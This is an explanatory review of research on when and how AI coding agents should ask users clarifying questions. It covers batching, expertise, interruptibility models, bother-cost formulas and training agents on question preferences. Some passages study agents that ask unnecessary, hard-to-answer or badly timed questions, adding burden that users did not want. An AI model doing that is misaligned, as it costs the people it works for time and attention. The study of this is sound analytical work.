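| Felt anxious | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Felt they were missing important notifications | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Times they unlocked their phones | 57 | 50 | 37 | 46 |

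Delivering notifications in three batches a day improved concentration and reduced stress compared with normal delivery. Hourly batches made people feel less interrupted but had no other significant effect. People who received no notifications were more anxious, which Fitz and colleagues attribute to worry about what they were missing.

The differences are moderate, and the researchers didn't adjust their comparisons for the large number of outcomes they measured. They also left out 108 people who hadn't completed enough of the surveys. People dropped out at about the same rate with normal notifications as with the changed ones, so leaving them out probably didn't favour batching.

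For agents, the result suggests that sending questions in a few predictable batches would be easier on the user than sending them as they arise. But participants in the three-a-day group felt more strongly that they were missing something important, and a user whose agent was stuck on a question really would be missing something. If an agent worked around the clock and asked its questions only at 9am, 3pm and 9pm, a question that came up at a random time would wait four and a half hours on average. That delay is acceptable if the agent has other work or can continue on a guess, but otherwise work stops until the user answers.

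Negotiated interruption reduces this problem. The agent can post its question quietly and say whether it has stopped work, and the user can answer right away or at their next break.

### Questions and plans before the work

Several coding agents can already ask the user questions before they start. Trinh and colleagues cite the question tool in Anthropic's Claude Code and interactive modes in OpenAI's Codex and Cursor, an AI code editor. In their view, agents rarely use these at the right time.

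Anthropic's agents can ask at most four questions at a time, so a list of ten would need three sets. If the user answers the sets one after another, splitting the list adds little disruption, because the user switches tasks only once. The limit also forces the agent to decide which questions matter most, although the agent can still send another set ten minutes later.

Claude Code can also propose a plan for the user to approve or reject. This is another form of batching, but the user corrects wrong assumptions instead of answering every question. Suppose the agent lists ten assumptions, each with an 80% chance of being right, so that two are wrong on average. If the user takes a minute to read the list and a minute to correct each mistake, the expected time is 3 minutes, compared with 10 minutes for answering ten questions at a minute each.

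Like assumptions listed in a chat, a plan helps only if the user reads it. Anthropic's figure that users reject 39% of plans suggests that many read at least part of them. But a plan written before the agent has looked at the files will miss the same gaps as a list of questions written at that point.

The faults listed by Pu and colleagues, who created LHAW, include asking after the agent already needed the answer, and asking three or more questions, all within the first 10% of the run, without exploring in between. For short jobs, the advice to explore before asking is hard to follow together with the advice to settle the goal within the first 10%, because in a run of 20 actions the agent would have only two in which to look around.

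### A mixed policy

The conflict is less serious if the agent looks at the material before acting on it. For example, it can check which columns a database has without committing to a report based on any of them. The agent can spend a few minutes reading, without changing anything, and then send the user one set of questions while the user is still likely to be nearby. If the request leaves the goal itself unclear, the agent should ask about that immediately, because the answer determines what to read.

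The questions asked at the start should cover the goal and any detail that much of the early work depends on. For smaller matters, the agent can state its assumptions in a plan. Questions that come up later can wait for a time the user has chosen or for the next time the user checks in, as long as the agent can keep working. The agent should interrupt sooner only if it is about to do something hard to undo, or if it has run out of other work and waiting would be worse than interrupting.

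This policy can save time even if the early questions miss some of the gaps. Suppose half of the agent's early questions are useful in the job that needs four answers, where each switch takes 5 minutes and each answer takes 1 minute. Asking for the four answers separately takes the user 24 minutes.

| Necessary questions found before starting | Early questions asked | Questions left for later | User's time (minutes) |
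|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 13 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 17 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 21 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 25 |

If the user is still at the screen when the early questions arrive, each total falls by up to 5 minutes.

The weakest assumption is that a short look will reveal enough of the gaps. The best model on Trinh and colleagues' leaderboard found 53%, but it had the whole run to find them. Their test without database access shows what an agent misses if it sees only the request, but they didn't test one that could read everything and had to ask before starting. If five minutes of reading turns up only one of the four necessary questions, and the user has already gone back to other work, asking early takes slightly more of the user's time than asking each question as it comes up.

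## Experts, novices and experienced users

A user's knowledge also affects the cost and value of a question. Domain expertise is knowledge of the task's subject, while tool experience is practice with a particular assistant. A user can have one without the other. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives the example of an accountant who has never used the programming language Python but knows exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce. The accountant is an expert for that task, while a senior engineer asking a first question about Rust, another programming language, is a beginner.

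### How expertise changes the choice

Experts find technical questions easier to answer, so being asked one is less of a burden. But they also notice sooner when the assistant has guessed wrong, so a wrong guess does less harm. Their time may be worth more too, but that doesn't clearly favor asking or guessing, because answering a question and correcting a mistake both take time.

Let d be the amount by which the user's answer reduces the chance of a mistake, and a the minutes it takes to answer. A mistake wastes h minutes of the user's own time and causes other losses worth x. If each minute of the user's time is worth w, asking pays when

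d(wh + x) > wa, or d(h + x/w) > a.

If a mistake wastes only the user's own time, x is zero and w drops out. A consultant who charges three times as much as a colleague should then get the same questions. A higher rate is a reason to ask fewer questions only when part of the loss is something other than the user's time, such as the agent's running time or losses to the company's customers.

### One request from two users

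Suppose a theatre's website sometimes sells the same seat twice, and a user tells a coding agent to fix this. The agent could reserve a seat as soon as a customer selects it, or give it to whichever customer pays first. It estimates a 70% chance that the user would prefer the second option.

The request could come from the developer who maintains the site or from the theatre's manager, who can't program. The agent could ask either of them a technical question, such as "Should I lock the seat record on selection, or check for conflicts at payment?" It could also ask about the result they want, such as "If two people pick the same seat, should the first to click have ten minutes to pay, or should the seat go to whoever pays first?"

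The developer would spot a wrong guess when reading the new code and lose 15 minutes, while the manager would find out from angry customers and lose five hours. These numbers and the others in the table are invented for illustration.

| Who answers which question | Minutes to answer | Chance the answer is right | Minutes a wrong guess would waste | Net gain from asking (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
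| Developer, technical | 0.5 | 98% | 15 | 3.7 |
| Manager, technical | 5 | 50% | 300 | −5 |
| Manager, about results | 1 | 95% | 300 | 74 |

The manager gains far more than the developer from a good question but nothing from the technical one. The 5-minute loss assumes that the agent recognises that the manager is guessing at random and keeps to its own guess. If it follows the manager's answer instead, its chance of a mistake rises from 30% to 50%, and the net loss is 65 minutes.

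The manager can answer the question about results because they are an expert at selling tickets, though a novice at databases. The developer can probably answer it as quickly as the technical question. A contractor who joined last week might take longer, because the choice depends on how the theatre wants to treat its customers.

### Questions that people can answer

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) tried to find out what makes a question answerable. They used GPT-5 to remove some of the details from 500 real reports of software problems. GPT-5 and a smaller model, GPT-5 nano, then wrote questions about what was missing. A question counted as answerable if the original report contained the answer.

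Answerable questions tended to be about behaviour that a user could observe, such as which web address appears in an error message. Unanswerable ones were often about the program's internal state, such as which part of its error handling had failed.

The researchers then trained a small model to ask relevant and answerable questions. With this model's questions, a coding agent solved 36.8% of the problems, about as many as with GPT-5's. The small model asked an average of 3.0 questions per problem, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. The training also rewarded the model for avoiding repetition, so better wording explains only part of the difference.

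GPT-5 played the user in this experiment and answered from the complete problem report, so the results reflect what people write in such reports, which may be less than they know. Most people who write them are programmers, and the theatre manager could probably answer fewer of the questions.

Questions about errors can be more useful than questions about desired results. In a separate analysis of 700 cases, missing error information was more strongly linked to failure than missing information about what the software should do, although the difference was within the margin of error. The agent might learn more by asking the manager what the two customers saw on their screens, which is still a question about something observable.

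### Tool experience in Claude Code

People with more experience using an agent know better which jobs it can handle alone. In February 2026, Anthropic published data on how people's use of its coding agent, Claude Code, changes as they gain experience. The data covered the use of full auto-approval, a setting that lets the agent act without asking permission, and how often users stopped the agent while it was working.

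| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupted the agent | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds.

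Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action in advance, so they rarely need to stop the agent. Experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong, though they interrupt fewer than 10% of turns.

These figures don't show how many clarifying questions experienced users will tolerate. Auto-approval removes permission requests, but the agent can still ask what the user wants. Anthropic measured how often the agent asked for clarification, but broke the results down by task complexity, not by the user's experience.

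Anthropic reports that, on the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. The company also reports that the agent asked more than twice as often on these tasks as on the simplest ones. It warns that the agent may still ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments.

Of the agent's stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, so about half were clarifying questions in the sense used here. In most of the others, the agent needed test results or diagnostic information (21% of all stops), login details or other access (12%), or approval for an action (11%).

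Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. The agent might have prevented some of these by asking first. Another 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude itself classified the reasons from transcripts, and people couldn't check them all because of privacy limits.

### Why experienced users behave differently

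Anthropic thinks the gradual rise in auto-approval reflects growing trust. That is plausible, but trust alone should make people interrupt less, and they interrupted more. Both trends may occur because users who review each action can correct the agent by refusing a request, while users who auto-approve have to interrupt it. Interruptions could then rise even if the amount of correction stayed the same.

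Settings are another explanation for the difference between new and experienced users. When Anthropic collected the data, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed this setting, and some new users may not have changed it yet. Anthropic has since switched most plans to automatic checking, so new users now start with far fewer permission requests and the difference is probably smaller.

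Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which Anthropic suggests as a reason for the extra interruptions. In its data, users interrupt more often when tasks are complex. Harder tasks could also explain some of the auto-approval, because approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of steps.

The article doesn't discuss which users stay. The auto-approval data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February was averaging about five a day. People who found the agent frustrating had probably left long before reaching that many.

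Differences in who stops using the agent could produce the whole trend even if nobody changed their behaviour. Suppose 20 of every 100 new users always auto-approve and the other 80 never do. If all 20 keep using the agent but only 30 of the 80 do, the rate of auto-approval rises from 20% to 40%. Such a large gap in dropout between the two groups is unlikely, so at least some users probably did change. Following the same people over time would show how many.

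Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Better models may have reduced the need to intervene, regardless of any effect of experience.

### Do experienced users want to be left alone?

Surveys suggest that experienced users still want some contact with the agent. *Hedwig* (2026), a paper on adjustable oversight of coding agents, reports a survey of 21 people in which 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones. Only two wanted check-ins limited to risky or unexpected events. All but one had programmed for at least eight years, and all but one used coding agents at least weekly, so the survey can't separate domain expertise from tool experience.

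People with similar jobs also differ widely in how much freedom they give an agent. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The autonomy they reported giving agents varied much more between developers than between kinds of work. A system that decides how many questions to ask based only on the type of task would therefore miss most of the variation.

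Experience is only one possible reason for these differences. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 448 Microsoft developers in which those with more AI experience accepted more autonomy, as did those more willing to take risks. Developers accepted less autonomy when they were responsible for the outcome. An experienced user with a lot at stake may therefore still want to hear from the agent often.

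### How experts direct an agent

In June 2026, Anthropic published a second study of Claude Code, based on about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise in that task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It looked at how precise the instructions were, what the user asked it to verify, and whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user.

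People made about 70% of the planning decisions, which concern what to do, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, which concern how to do it. Deciding who should get a seat is planning, while deciding whether to lock the seat record is execution, which most users leave to the agent. This is another reason for the agent to ask about results, even when the user could answer the technical question.

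A novice's instruction led to about five actions by the agent and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Much of this difference comes from the kinds of work that experts do. After Anthropic adjusted for the type and value of the task, the user's occupation, the month and the model, each step up the expertise scale added only 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, the increase was about 41%, compared with 140% before the adjustment.

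If experts' instructions leave fewer gaps, the agent has less reason to ask them questions. The study didn't count the agent's questions, so it doesn't test this.

Experts also got better results. The figures below compare sessions with similar tasks. A session was "in trouble" if it showed clear evidence of a problem, such as a failed test or a frustrated user, and "abandoned" if it then failed without producing any code.

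| | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Success with firm evidence, such as passing tests | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

Training as a programmer mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related jobs had firm evidence of success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

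The link between expertise and success may be partly circular, since Claude judged both from the same transcript. A user who asks the agent to run tests looks more expert, and the tests provide the evidence of success. A user whose session goes badly may also look less expert because the agent has to correct more misunderstandings. Partial success doesn't require firm evidence, so this problem is smaller for that measure. Novices still did clearly worse on it.

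Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels. To choose how to word its questions, an assistant may therefore only need to recognise novices, which should be easier than placing everyone on a five-point scale.

A well-chosen question might help novices who run into trouble more than any other users. But these novices are also the most likely to give up, and a question they can't answer might make them do so. Anthropic's data don't show which effect is larger.

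### Guessing expertise from what people write

A company can count a user's sessions with its assistant, but it usually has to infer the user's domain expertise from the conversation. Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Right Language*, looked at how well Microsoft's Bing Copilot did this in 25,033 conversations from June 2024. GPT-4 rated each user's expertise from the user's messages alone, then estimated from Copilot's replies alone what level of user they seemed to be written for.

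Copilot's replies seemed to be meant for someone more expert than the user in 57.4% of conversations and for someone less expert in 4.2%. The second figure is low partly because GPT-4 rated 63.9% of users as novices, the lowest level, and a reply can't be aimed any lower than that. Among the other users, about 12% got replies that seemed to be meant for someone less expert.

Some of these mismatches may also be errors by GPT-4. Three of the researchers checked its ratings on 150 conversations, using a simpler three-level scale, and found the ratings correct at least 70% of the time.

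Underestimating users' expertise was weakly correlated with lower satisfaction on complex tasks (−0.15) and made no difference on simple ones. GPT-4 had also estimated satisfaction from the conversations. Users of every level seemed to prefer expert replies, so overestimating their expertise may do little harm when the assistant is giving an answer. It is likely to do more harm when the assistant is asking a question, because a theatre manager can skim past a technical sentence in a reply but has to understand a technical question to answer it.

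### When novices sound like experts

In ordinary use, technical vocabulary is some evidence of expertise. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared 1,198 questions that people had asked an assistant for a business software product. Experts' questions were slightly longer than those of intermediate users and contained almost twice as many technical terms.

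The pattern reversed when the researchers gave people an exam. Participants answered two sets of eight questions about the product. They could use the assistant and had ten minutes for each set. The analysis covers five novices, four intermediate users and four experts.

| Questions to the assistant | Novices | Intermediate users | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number per person | 17.6 | 12.0 | 10.3 |
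| Average length | 20.1 | 9.3 | 10.8 |
| Technical terms per question | 1.97 | 1.60 | 1.22 |
| Expertise as judged by a language model (0–2) | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.44 |

Novices often copied the wording of the exam despite instructions not to. Their questions were therefore the longest and most technical, and the language model rated them as the most expert. Li and colleagues warn that an assistant relying on these signals would give novices short answers full of jargon.

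The study was small and the exam made copying unusually tempting. But people also paste error messages, emails from colleagues and lines from a specification into an assistant. If the theatre manager pastes in a database error, the agent shouldn't conclude that the manager understands databases.

How people use an answer may be a better sign of expertise. The experts mainly used the assistant to check what they already thought, and were more likely to recognise and ignore its false statements. This also supports the idea that experts notice wrong guesses sooner. But an assistant sees this behaviour only after it has answered, which is too late to help with its first question.

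### Asking people how much they know

The assistant could instead ask. Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, began by showing how little a single question from a user reveals about their expertise. They had GPT-4o judge the user's expertise from the same question five times. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 100 means perfect agreement, its judgments scored 41 on one set of questions and 31 on another. On the second set, it answered "unknown" 83% of the time, which was arguably the right response.

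They then built a system that asks users follow-up questions about the subject before answering, to place them at one of five levels from novice to expert. It needed an average of 1.2 rounds of questions.

| | Correct level |
|---|---|
| Methods that asked nothing | 16–22% |
| With questions, simulated users | 77–87% |
| With questions, human participants | 56–77% |

The methods that asked nothing did about as well as picking a level at random. They had little chance of doing better, because Cao and Huang assigned each user's level independently of the user's question. In real conversations, the wording of the question would usually offer at least a few clues to the user's level.

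The human participants were also playing a part, each with an assigned level and a list of what someone at that level should know. Real novices have no such list and may be embarrassed to admit what they don't know, so their level may be harder to identify.

It is less clear how much the extra questions improved the answers. In the simulated conversations, ratings of how well answers suited the user's level rose by only about 4%, even though the system identified that level about four times as often. In the conversations with people, the average rating rose from about 3.4 to 4.6. When Cao and Huang removed the part of the system that decides what to ask about, some questions were too hard and frustrated the simulated users.

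### Is a question about expertise worth asking?

Asking users how proficient they are interrupts them, and the agent doesn't learn from the answer what they want. Like any other question, this one is useful only if the answer changes what the agent does.

In the theatre example, it wouldn't, because the question about results suits both the developer and the manager. Even if experts took 10 seconds longer to read that wording and made up a quarter of users, identifying them would save an average of only 2.5 seconds per question. Asking about proficiency takes 36 seconds (1.2 rounds at half a minute each), so the agent would have to ask at least 15 further questions to recover that time.

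The case for asking is stronger if the agent is about to write a long explanation, or if it must decide how carefully to check its work for a user who can't check it. The agent could also save the answer for later tasks, as long as it saves the subject too, because an expert in accounting may be new to Python.

An agent can also learn about the user from questions it needs to ask anyway. Along with the two ways of assigning seats, it could offer "Either is fine" and "I'm not sure what this means." Without these options, an expert who doesn't mind and a novice who doesn't understand might both tell the agent to decide, and a transcript doesn't always show the difference. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, has a category of "vague requesters" who leave out details and let the agent decide, but people may do this either because they don't mind or because they don't know enough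 to choose.

If the user is indifferent, the agent can choose whichever option is easier to build. If the user doesn't understand the choice, the agent should explain it in terms of what customers will see, or pick the option that is easier to reverse and tell the user what to look out for.

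## Learning how a particular user feels about being asked

A user who could easily answer a question may still not want to be asked. Someone who leaves a question unanswered may be in the middle of a presentation, in which case the assistant should try again in an hour. Or they may dislike questions and prefer to correct a draft, in which case the assistant should ask less from now on. The assistant sees the same silence whether the user is temporarily busy or has a lasting dislike of questions.

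Hui and Boutilier (2006), in *Who's Asking For Help?*, built this distinction into a text editor that offered to complete words. Their model describes each user by four fixed traits: how easily they get distracted, how much they like to work alone, how prone they are to frustration, and how often they need help. It also tracks two states that change during a session, current frustration and need for help. The editor estimates probabilities for all of these from the user's behaviour. Rapid clicking suggests frustration and erasing many characters suggests a need for help, while a pause could mean either a need for help or distraction.

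In simulations, the editor identified the right combination of traits, out of 36, within about 20 to 150 words of typing. But the simulated users behaved exactly as the model assumed, which real people may not.

### Recognising busy moments

One way to learn when people are busy is to ask them. *BusyBody* (Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, 2004) describes a program that did this on Microsoft employees' computers. During a training period, a small window popped up at random times with a chime and two buttons, "Busy" and "Not Busy". Users set the maximum number of prompts per hour, and a prompt disappeared if they didn't answer within 60 seconds.

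Meanwhile, the program recorded typing, mouse movements, the titles of open windows and how often the user switched between them. It also checked the calendar, monitored the microphone for conversation and estimated the user's location from wireless signals.

The program then paired each answer with the log from that moment and learned a Bayesian network, a model of how the logged facts together change the probability that the user is busy. Finally, like Horvitz and Apacible's earlier system, it weighted the user's cost for each state by the probability of that state:

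expected cost = p(busy) × cost when busy + p(not busy) × cost when not busy.

If an interruption costs a user $2 when they are busy and 20 cents otherwise, and the program estimates a 70% chance that they are busy, the expected cost is $1.46. Other software can then hold back any message worth less than that.

Horvitz and colleagues tested the predictions on four people after several weeks. The program was right 87% of the time for a program manager, 85% and 71% for two developers, and 70% for the leader of a development team. These figures are hard to judge without knowing how often each person was busy, because a program that always answered "busy" would be right 80% of the time for someone who was busy 80% of the time. The researchers also picked the test cases at random from the same weeks as the training cases, so a test case could come from the same afternoon as several training cases.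 This makes prediction easier than it would be for the following month.

In *Sensor-Based Statistical Models of Human Interruptibility*, Fogarty and his colleagues (2004) collected 600 hours of audio and video from the offices of four workers, who reported at random intervals how interruptible they were. They used the recordings to simulate what various sensors would have detected. Their best model distinguished "highly non-interruptible" moments from others 82.4% of the time, compared with 76.9% for people who watched the recordings and 68.0% for chance. A later study with real sensors and a more varied group of office workers also found that the models did at least as well as people.

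An AI assistant in a chat window has none of these sensors, and many users wouldn't want it to. An agent with access to the user's calendar already has some of the same information. A user can also say "I'm in meetings until three", and the agent learns more about the next few hours from that than it would from a log of mouse movements.

### Learning from fewer prompts

BusyBody had to interrupt people to learn when not to interrupt them, and its first four users found the prompts somewhat annoying. *Experience Sampling for Building Predictive User Models* (Kapoor and Horvitz, 2008) compared four ways of deciding when to prompt, using data from 37 Microsoft employees who each used one version for two weeks.

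The first version prompted the user at random. The second prompted whenever it estimated a 25% to 75% chance that the user was busy. The third estimated how much an answer would improve its predictions and prompted only if that improvement was worth more than the cost of interrupting, which it set at $2 for a busy user and $1 otherwise. The fourth did the same but could also set aside old answers that no longer fitted and bring them back later.

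| When the program prompted | Prompts per day | Share answered "busy" | Accuracy after two weeks | Annoyance (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 21.4 | 73% | 66% | 7.4 |
| When uncertain | 19.7 | 64% | 63% | 6.4 |
| When worth the cost | 16.2 | 63% | 71% | 6.2 |
| When worth the cost, with forgetting | 4.7 | 47% | 70% | 4.9 |

The version with forgetting needed less than a quarter as many prompts as random prompting and was at least as accurate. It also interrupted busy people less often and annoyed users less than the other three versions combined. The annoyance ratings probably understate its advantage, because every participant also received two random prompts an hour, which the researchers used to test the predictions, and nobody could tell these from the others.

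The accuracy figures are less impressive. In the group with random prompts, people answered "busy" 73% of the time, so a program that always predicted "busy" would probably have beaten the trained model's 66%, though that figure includes predictions from the first days, when the model had little to learn from. The study supports the claim that a system can learn the same amount from fewer prompts more strongly than the claim that it can learn enough to be useful.

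Fogarty proposed a different way to reduce the number of prompts, by combining data from many people. A new user would start with a model trained on other people's data and might see one prompt a day, compared with more than one an hour in his first study. Horvitz and colleagues had also built a version that started from a shared model and gave more weight to the user's own answers as they accumulated.

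Of the 36 people who completed Kapoor and Horvitz's survey, 22 thought the training was worth the effort, but 24 wanted the prompts limited to a short period. Prompts over a short period may be enough to learn someone's weekly routine, but they can't capture later changes, such as a new job three months afterward.

### Modelling willingness

BusyBody could learn that a person minds interruptions in some situations more than others, but it relied on the user to say how much. Robin Cohen and her students at the University of Waterloo developed a formula for this, which combines the user's willingness to help, what the user is doing and the kind of request. Jung (2010), in *Reasoning about Benefits and Costs of Interaction with Users*, sets out a version by Cheng, another member of the group:

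bother cost = unwillingness × attention × difficulty + (bother so far)^k.

"Bother so far" adds up the difficulty of all earlier requests, with each one counting 10% less for every unit of time that has passed. The exponent k depends on willingness, so earlier requests weigh more heavily on people who dislike them. Cheng suggested these values:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the request | 5 (easy) | 10 | 20 (hard) |
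| Attention | 0.75 (relaxed) | 1 | 1.25 (busy) |
| Unwillingness | 0.5 (willing) | 1 | 2 (unwilling) |
| Exponent k | 0.75 (willing) | 1 | 1.25 (unwilling) |

Asking what someone prefers is usually easy, for instance, while asking them to choose a plan of action is harder.

If an agent has sent a user three requests of medium difficulty, one, two and three units of time ago, and is considering a fourth, the bother cost is about 15 for a willing user who is relaxed and 17 for one who is busy. For an unwilling user, the figures are 69 and 79. In this model, a user's lasting willingness to be asked matters far more than how busy they are at the time, so waiting for a quiet moment does little to reduce the burden on someone who dislikes questions.

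That conclusion depends on possible values that Cheng proposed but didn't measure. One of them happens to be close to a measurement. With no earlier requests, Cheng's cost for a busy user is 67% higher than for a relaxed one, and Adamczyk and Bailey found 56% more annoyance when they interrupted people at bad moments instead of good ones. No comparable measurement supports the values for willingness.

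The formula improves on the linear costs used in most experiments with language models, because the fourth question in a row is more of a burden than the first. It also lets that burden grow at different rates for different people. *The Need for an Interaction Cost Model in Adaptive Interfaces* (Hui, Gustafson and colleagues, 2008) found similar differences for another kind of disruption, in which 12 people typed while pop-up boxes appeared over the text. As boxes that covered the target letter became more opaque, typing time changed linearly for half of the participants and nonlinearly for the other half.

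The Waterloo models also multiply the value of information by the probability that the user responds. In *A user modeling approach for reasoning about interaction sensitive to bother*, Cohen, Jung and colleagues apply this approach to hospital emergency rooms, where a system might have to choose between a specialist who is likely to help but has already had several calls and one who is less suitable but free. Jung tested his version only in simulations, where he set each specialist's willingness himself, whereas a real system would have to learn it.

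### Training an agent to follow preferences

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, trained Seed-OSS-36B, an openly available language model, on simulated users with different preferences about questions. Its tasks were to find the parts of a program that need changing to fix a reported fault, and to answer difficult research questions with a search tool. Another model had shortened the requests until they were vague. For example, it cut fault reports from an average of 194 words to 11. GPT-5-Nano played the user and could see the full request.

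The researchers defined 20 preferences and used 12 in training. Some concern how much or when to ask: no questions, at least three, only at the beginning, all in one message, one at a time, or only after the agent has tried to solve the problem itself. Others concern wording, such as a preference for short, detailed, multiple-choice, or non-technical questions.

They held back the other eight preferences for testing. All eight are about the form of a question: in Italian, in at least five languages, in capital letters, without commas, in JSON, with a joke, with a snippet of code or text, or in exactly three sentences. The agent followed these preferences more often after training, but this doesn't show that it would respect an unfamiliar preference about how often or when to ask.

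The agent's reward had three parts:

- **Task:** up to 1 for a correct result.
- **Effort:** a bonus of 0.05 if every question was one the user could answer from the full request. The agent lost 0.1 for each question the user couldn't answer and 0.5 for each one that would require extra work, such as reading code.
- **Preference:** a bonus of 0.05 for following the user's preference, with penalties for violations. A question that was too long cost 0.1, and a question without options cost 0.5 if the user wanted multiple choice. Asking anything at all cost 1 if the user wanted no questions.

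The last penalty is as large as the reward for a perfect result. If the agent asks such a user one easy question and then solves the task, its total is 1 + 0.05 − 1 = 0.05. An agent that obeys and gets the task completely wrong scores about the same.

The table shows the results on vague requests. "Easy questions" is the percentage of sessions that required little effort from the user. A session failed this test if any question was hard to answer, or if the agent got the task wrong without asking anything.

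| | Software: task score | Software: easy questions | Software: preference followed | Research: task score | Research: easy questions | Research: preference followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 56 | 37 | 13 | 23 | 43 | 71 |
| Before training | 39 | 44 | 69 | 18 | 38 | 65 |
| Full training | 56 | 76 | 89 | 27 | 48 | 77 |
| Without the effort reward | 53 | 38 | 94 | 23 | 45 | 77 |
| Without the preference reward | 55 | 87 | 47 | 27 | 47 | 55 |
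| Task reward only | 57 | 42 | 57 | 25 | 40 | 48 |

Full training raised the model's average score across all six measures by 16.7 points over the same model before training, although the paper's abstract presents this as a gain over strong models including GPT-5. The trained model scored 21.6 points higher than GPT-5. On the software task, the two were equally good at finding the fault, so the whole gap on that task came from how they asked questions. GPT-5 had not been trained on these measures, and OpenAI has since replaced it.

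The results from training without some of the rewards are more informative than the comparison with GPT-5. When Sun and colleagues rewarded only the task result, training made the agent worse at following preferences. Adding rewards for limiting user effort and following preferences reversed this with almost no loss in task score. These two rewards also conflict with each other. Without the preference reward, more of the agent's software sessions required little effort from the user, and without the effort reward, the agent followed software users' preferences slightly more often.

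In a preliminary experiment without penalties or bonuses for questions, the agent asked an average of 4.7 questions, and only half were good. With penalties, it asked an average of 0.8, and 90% were good. Adding bonuses raised the average to 1.1, and 93% were good.

The agent also learned to ask mainly when the request was vague. It asked at least one question in every vague software task, up from half before training. Either these tests included no users who wanted no questions, or the agent questioned them anyway. The preference scores don't show which, because Sun and colleagues counted only sessions in which the agent asked something, so an agent gets no credit for respecting a wish for no questions.

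The results also varied with the model playing the user. When Sun and colleagues replaced GPT-5-Nano with four other models, the trained agent's score for easy questions ranged from 75 to 89 and its score for following preferences from 83 to 96. On a harder test, in which the agent had to repair the software as well as find the fault, training raised success on vague requests from 29% to about 36% but slightly lowered it on complete requests, from 56% to 53%.

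### Following a preference is not the same as learning it

Sun and colleagues almost certainly told the agent what each user preferred. They describe the bonus as a reward for complying with the user's "stated preference". Guessing also couldn't explain why, early in training, the agent put its questions in JSON nearly 100% of the time for users who wanted this, even in a version that got no reward for following preferences.

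The experiment therefore shows that training can make an agent better at following instructions about questions, but not that the agent can work out a preference from how somebody reacts. In practice, users would have to state their preference, for example on a settings page, and the assistant would have to infer it over several tasks for those who never do.

Sun and colleagues also tested the trained agent with 33 programmers, who worked on 100 software repairs with each of three models and rated every session. The programmers gave the trained agent an average overall score of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the same model before training and 3.79 for GPT-5. GPT-5 solved more of the problems, 85% compared with 71%, so the trained agent's questions probably helped it score nearly as well.

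The trained agent asked at least one question in 98% of sessions, compared with 35% for the other two models. Participants judged the number of questions about right in 79% of its sessions, and often said that the other models asked too little. But they also felt that its sessions took more effort, and it asked more high-effort questions as well as more low-effort ones. Some complained about generic questions, or said that the agent kept asking for details they couldn't give. Sun and colleagues attribute part of the extra effort to the simulated users, whose ratings didn't match what real people find hard.

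Participants had the full problem description and the correct solution on their screens, so answering was easier than it would be for most people who report a fault. They were also paid for each task and had no other work to return to. The 79% figure is therefore better evidence about questions to a user who is present than about questions to one who has left. In their comments, participants mention required styles, such as multiple choice, which suggests that the researchers assigned at least some of the preferences. In that case, participants were judging whether the agent followed an instruction, and they judged that it did in 68% of sessions.

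### When the system stops collecting evidence

An assistant that has to infer a preference from behaviour can get stuck. Suppose it starts with a Beta(8,2) belief about how likely a user is to answer a question. This is a standard way to represent an uncertain probability, and here it works as if the assistant had already seen the user answer eight questions and ignore two, so its estimate is 80%. Each question takes 1 minute of the user's time, whether or not they answer, and an answer saves them 2 minutes. Asking is worthwhile as long as the estimate is above 50%.

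The user then ignores one question after another.

| Questions ignored in a row | Estimated chance of an answer | Expected gain from asking (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8/10 = 80% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 8/13 = 62% | 0.23 |
| 6 | 8/16 = 50% | 0 |
| 7 | 8/17 = 47% | −0.06 |

After the seventh, asking is no longer worthwhile, so the assistant stops. It then sees neither answers nor ignored questions, so its estimate stays at 8/17 whatever happens to the user. The assistant would have corrected an estimate that was too high, because it would have kept asking, but it can't correct one that is too low. Hui and Boutilier found the same weakness in a version of their editor that never offered help. It avoided all penalties but couldn't detect when a user needed something.

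How often would this happen to someone who is willing to answer? In this example, the assistant stops for good once ignored questions outnumber answered ones by seven. If a user answers each question independently with probability p, and p is above one half, the chance that this ever happens is

((1 − p)/p)^7.

That is less than one in 10,000 for a user who answers 80% of questions, about 6% for one who answers 60%, and 25% for one who answers 55%. The rule therefore mostly stops questions to users who gain little from them anyway (0.2 minutes each for the 60% user and 0.1 for the 55% user).

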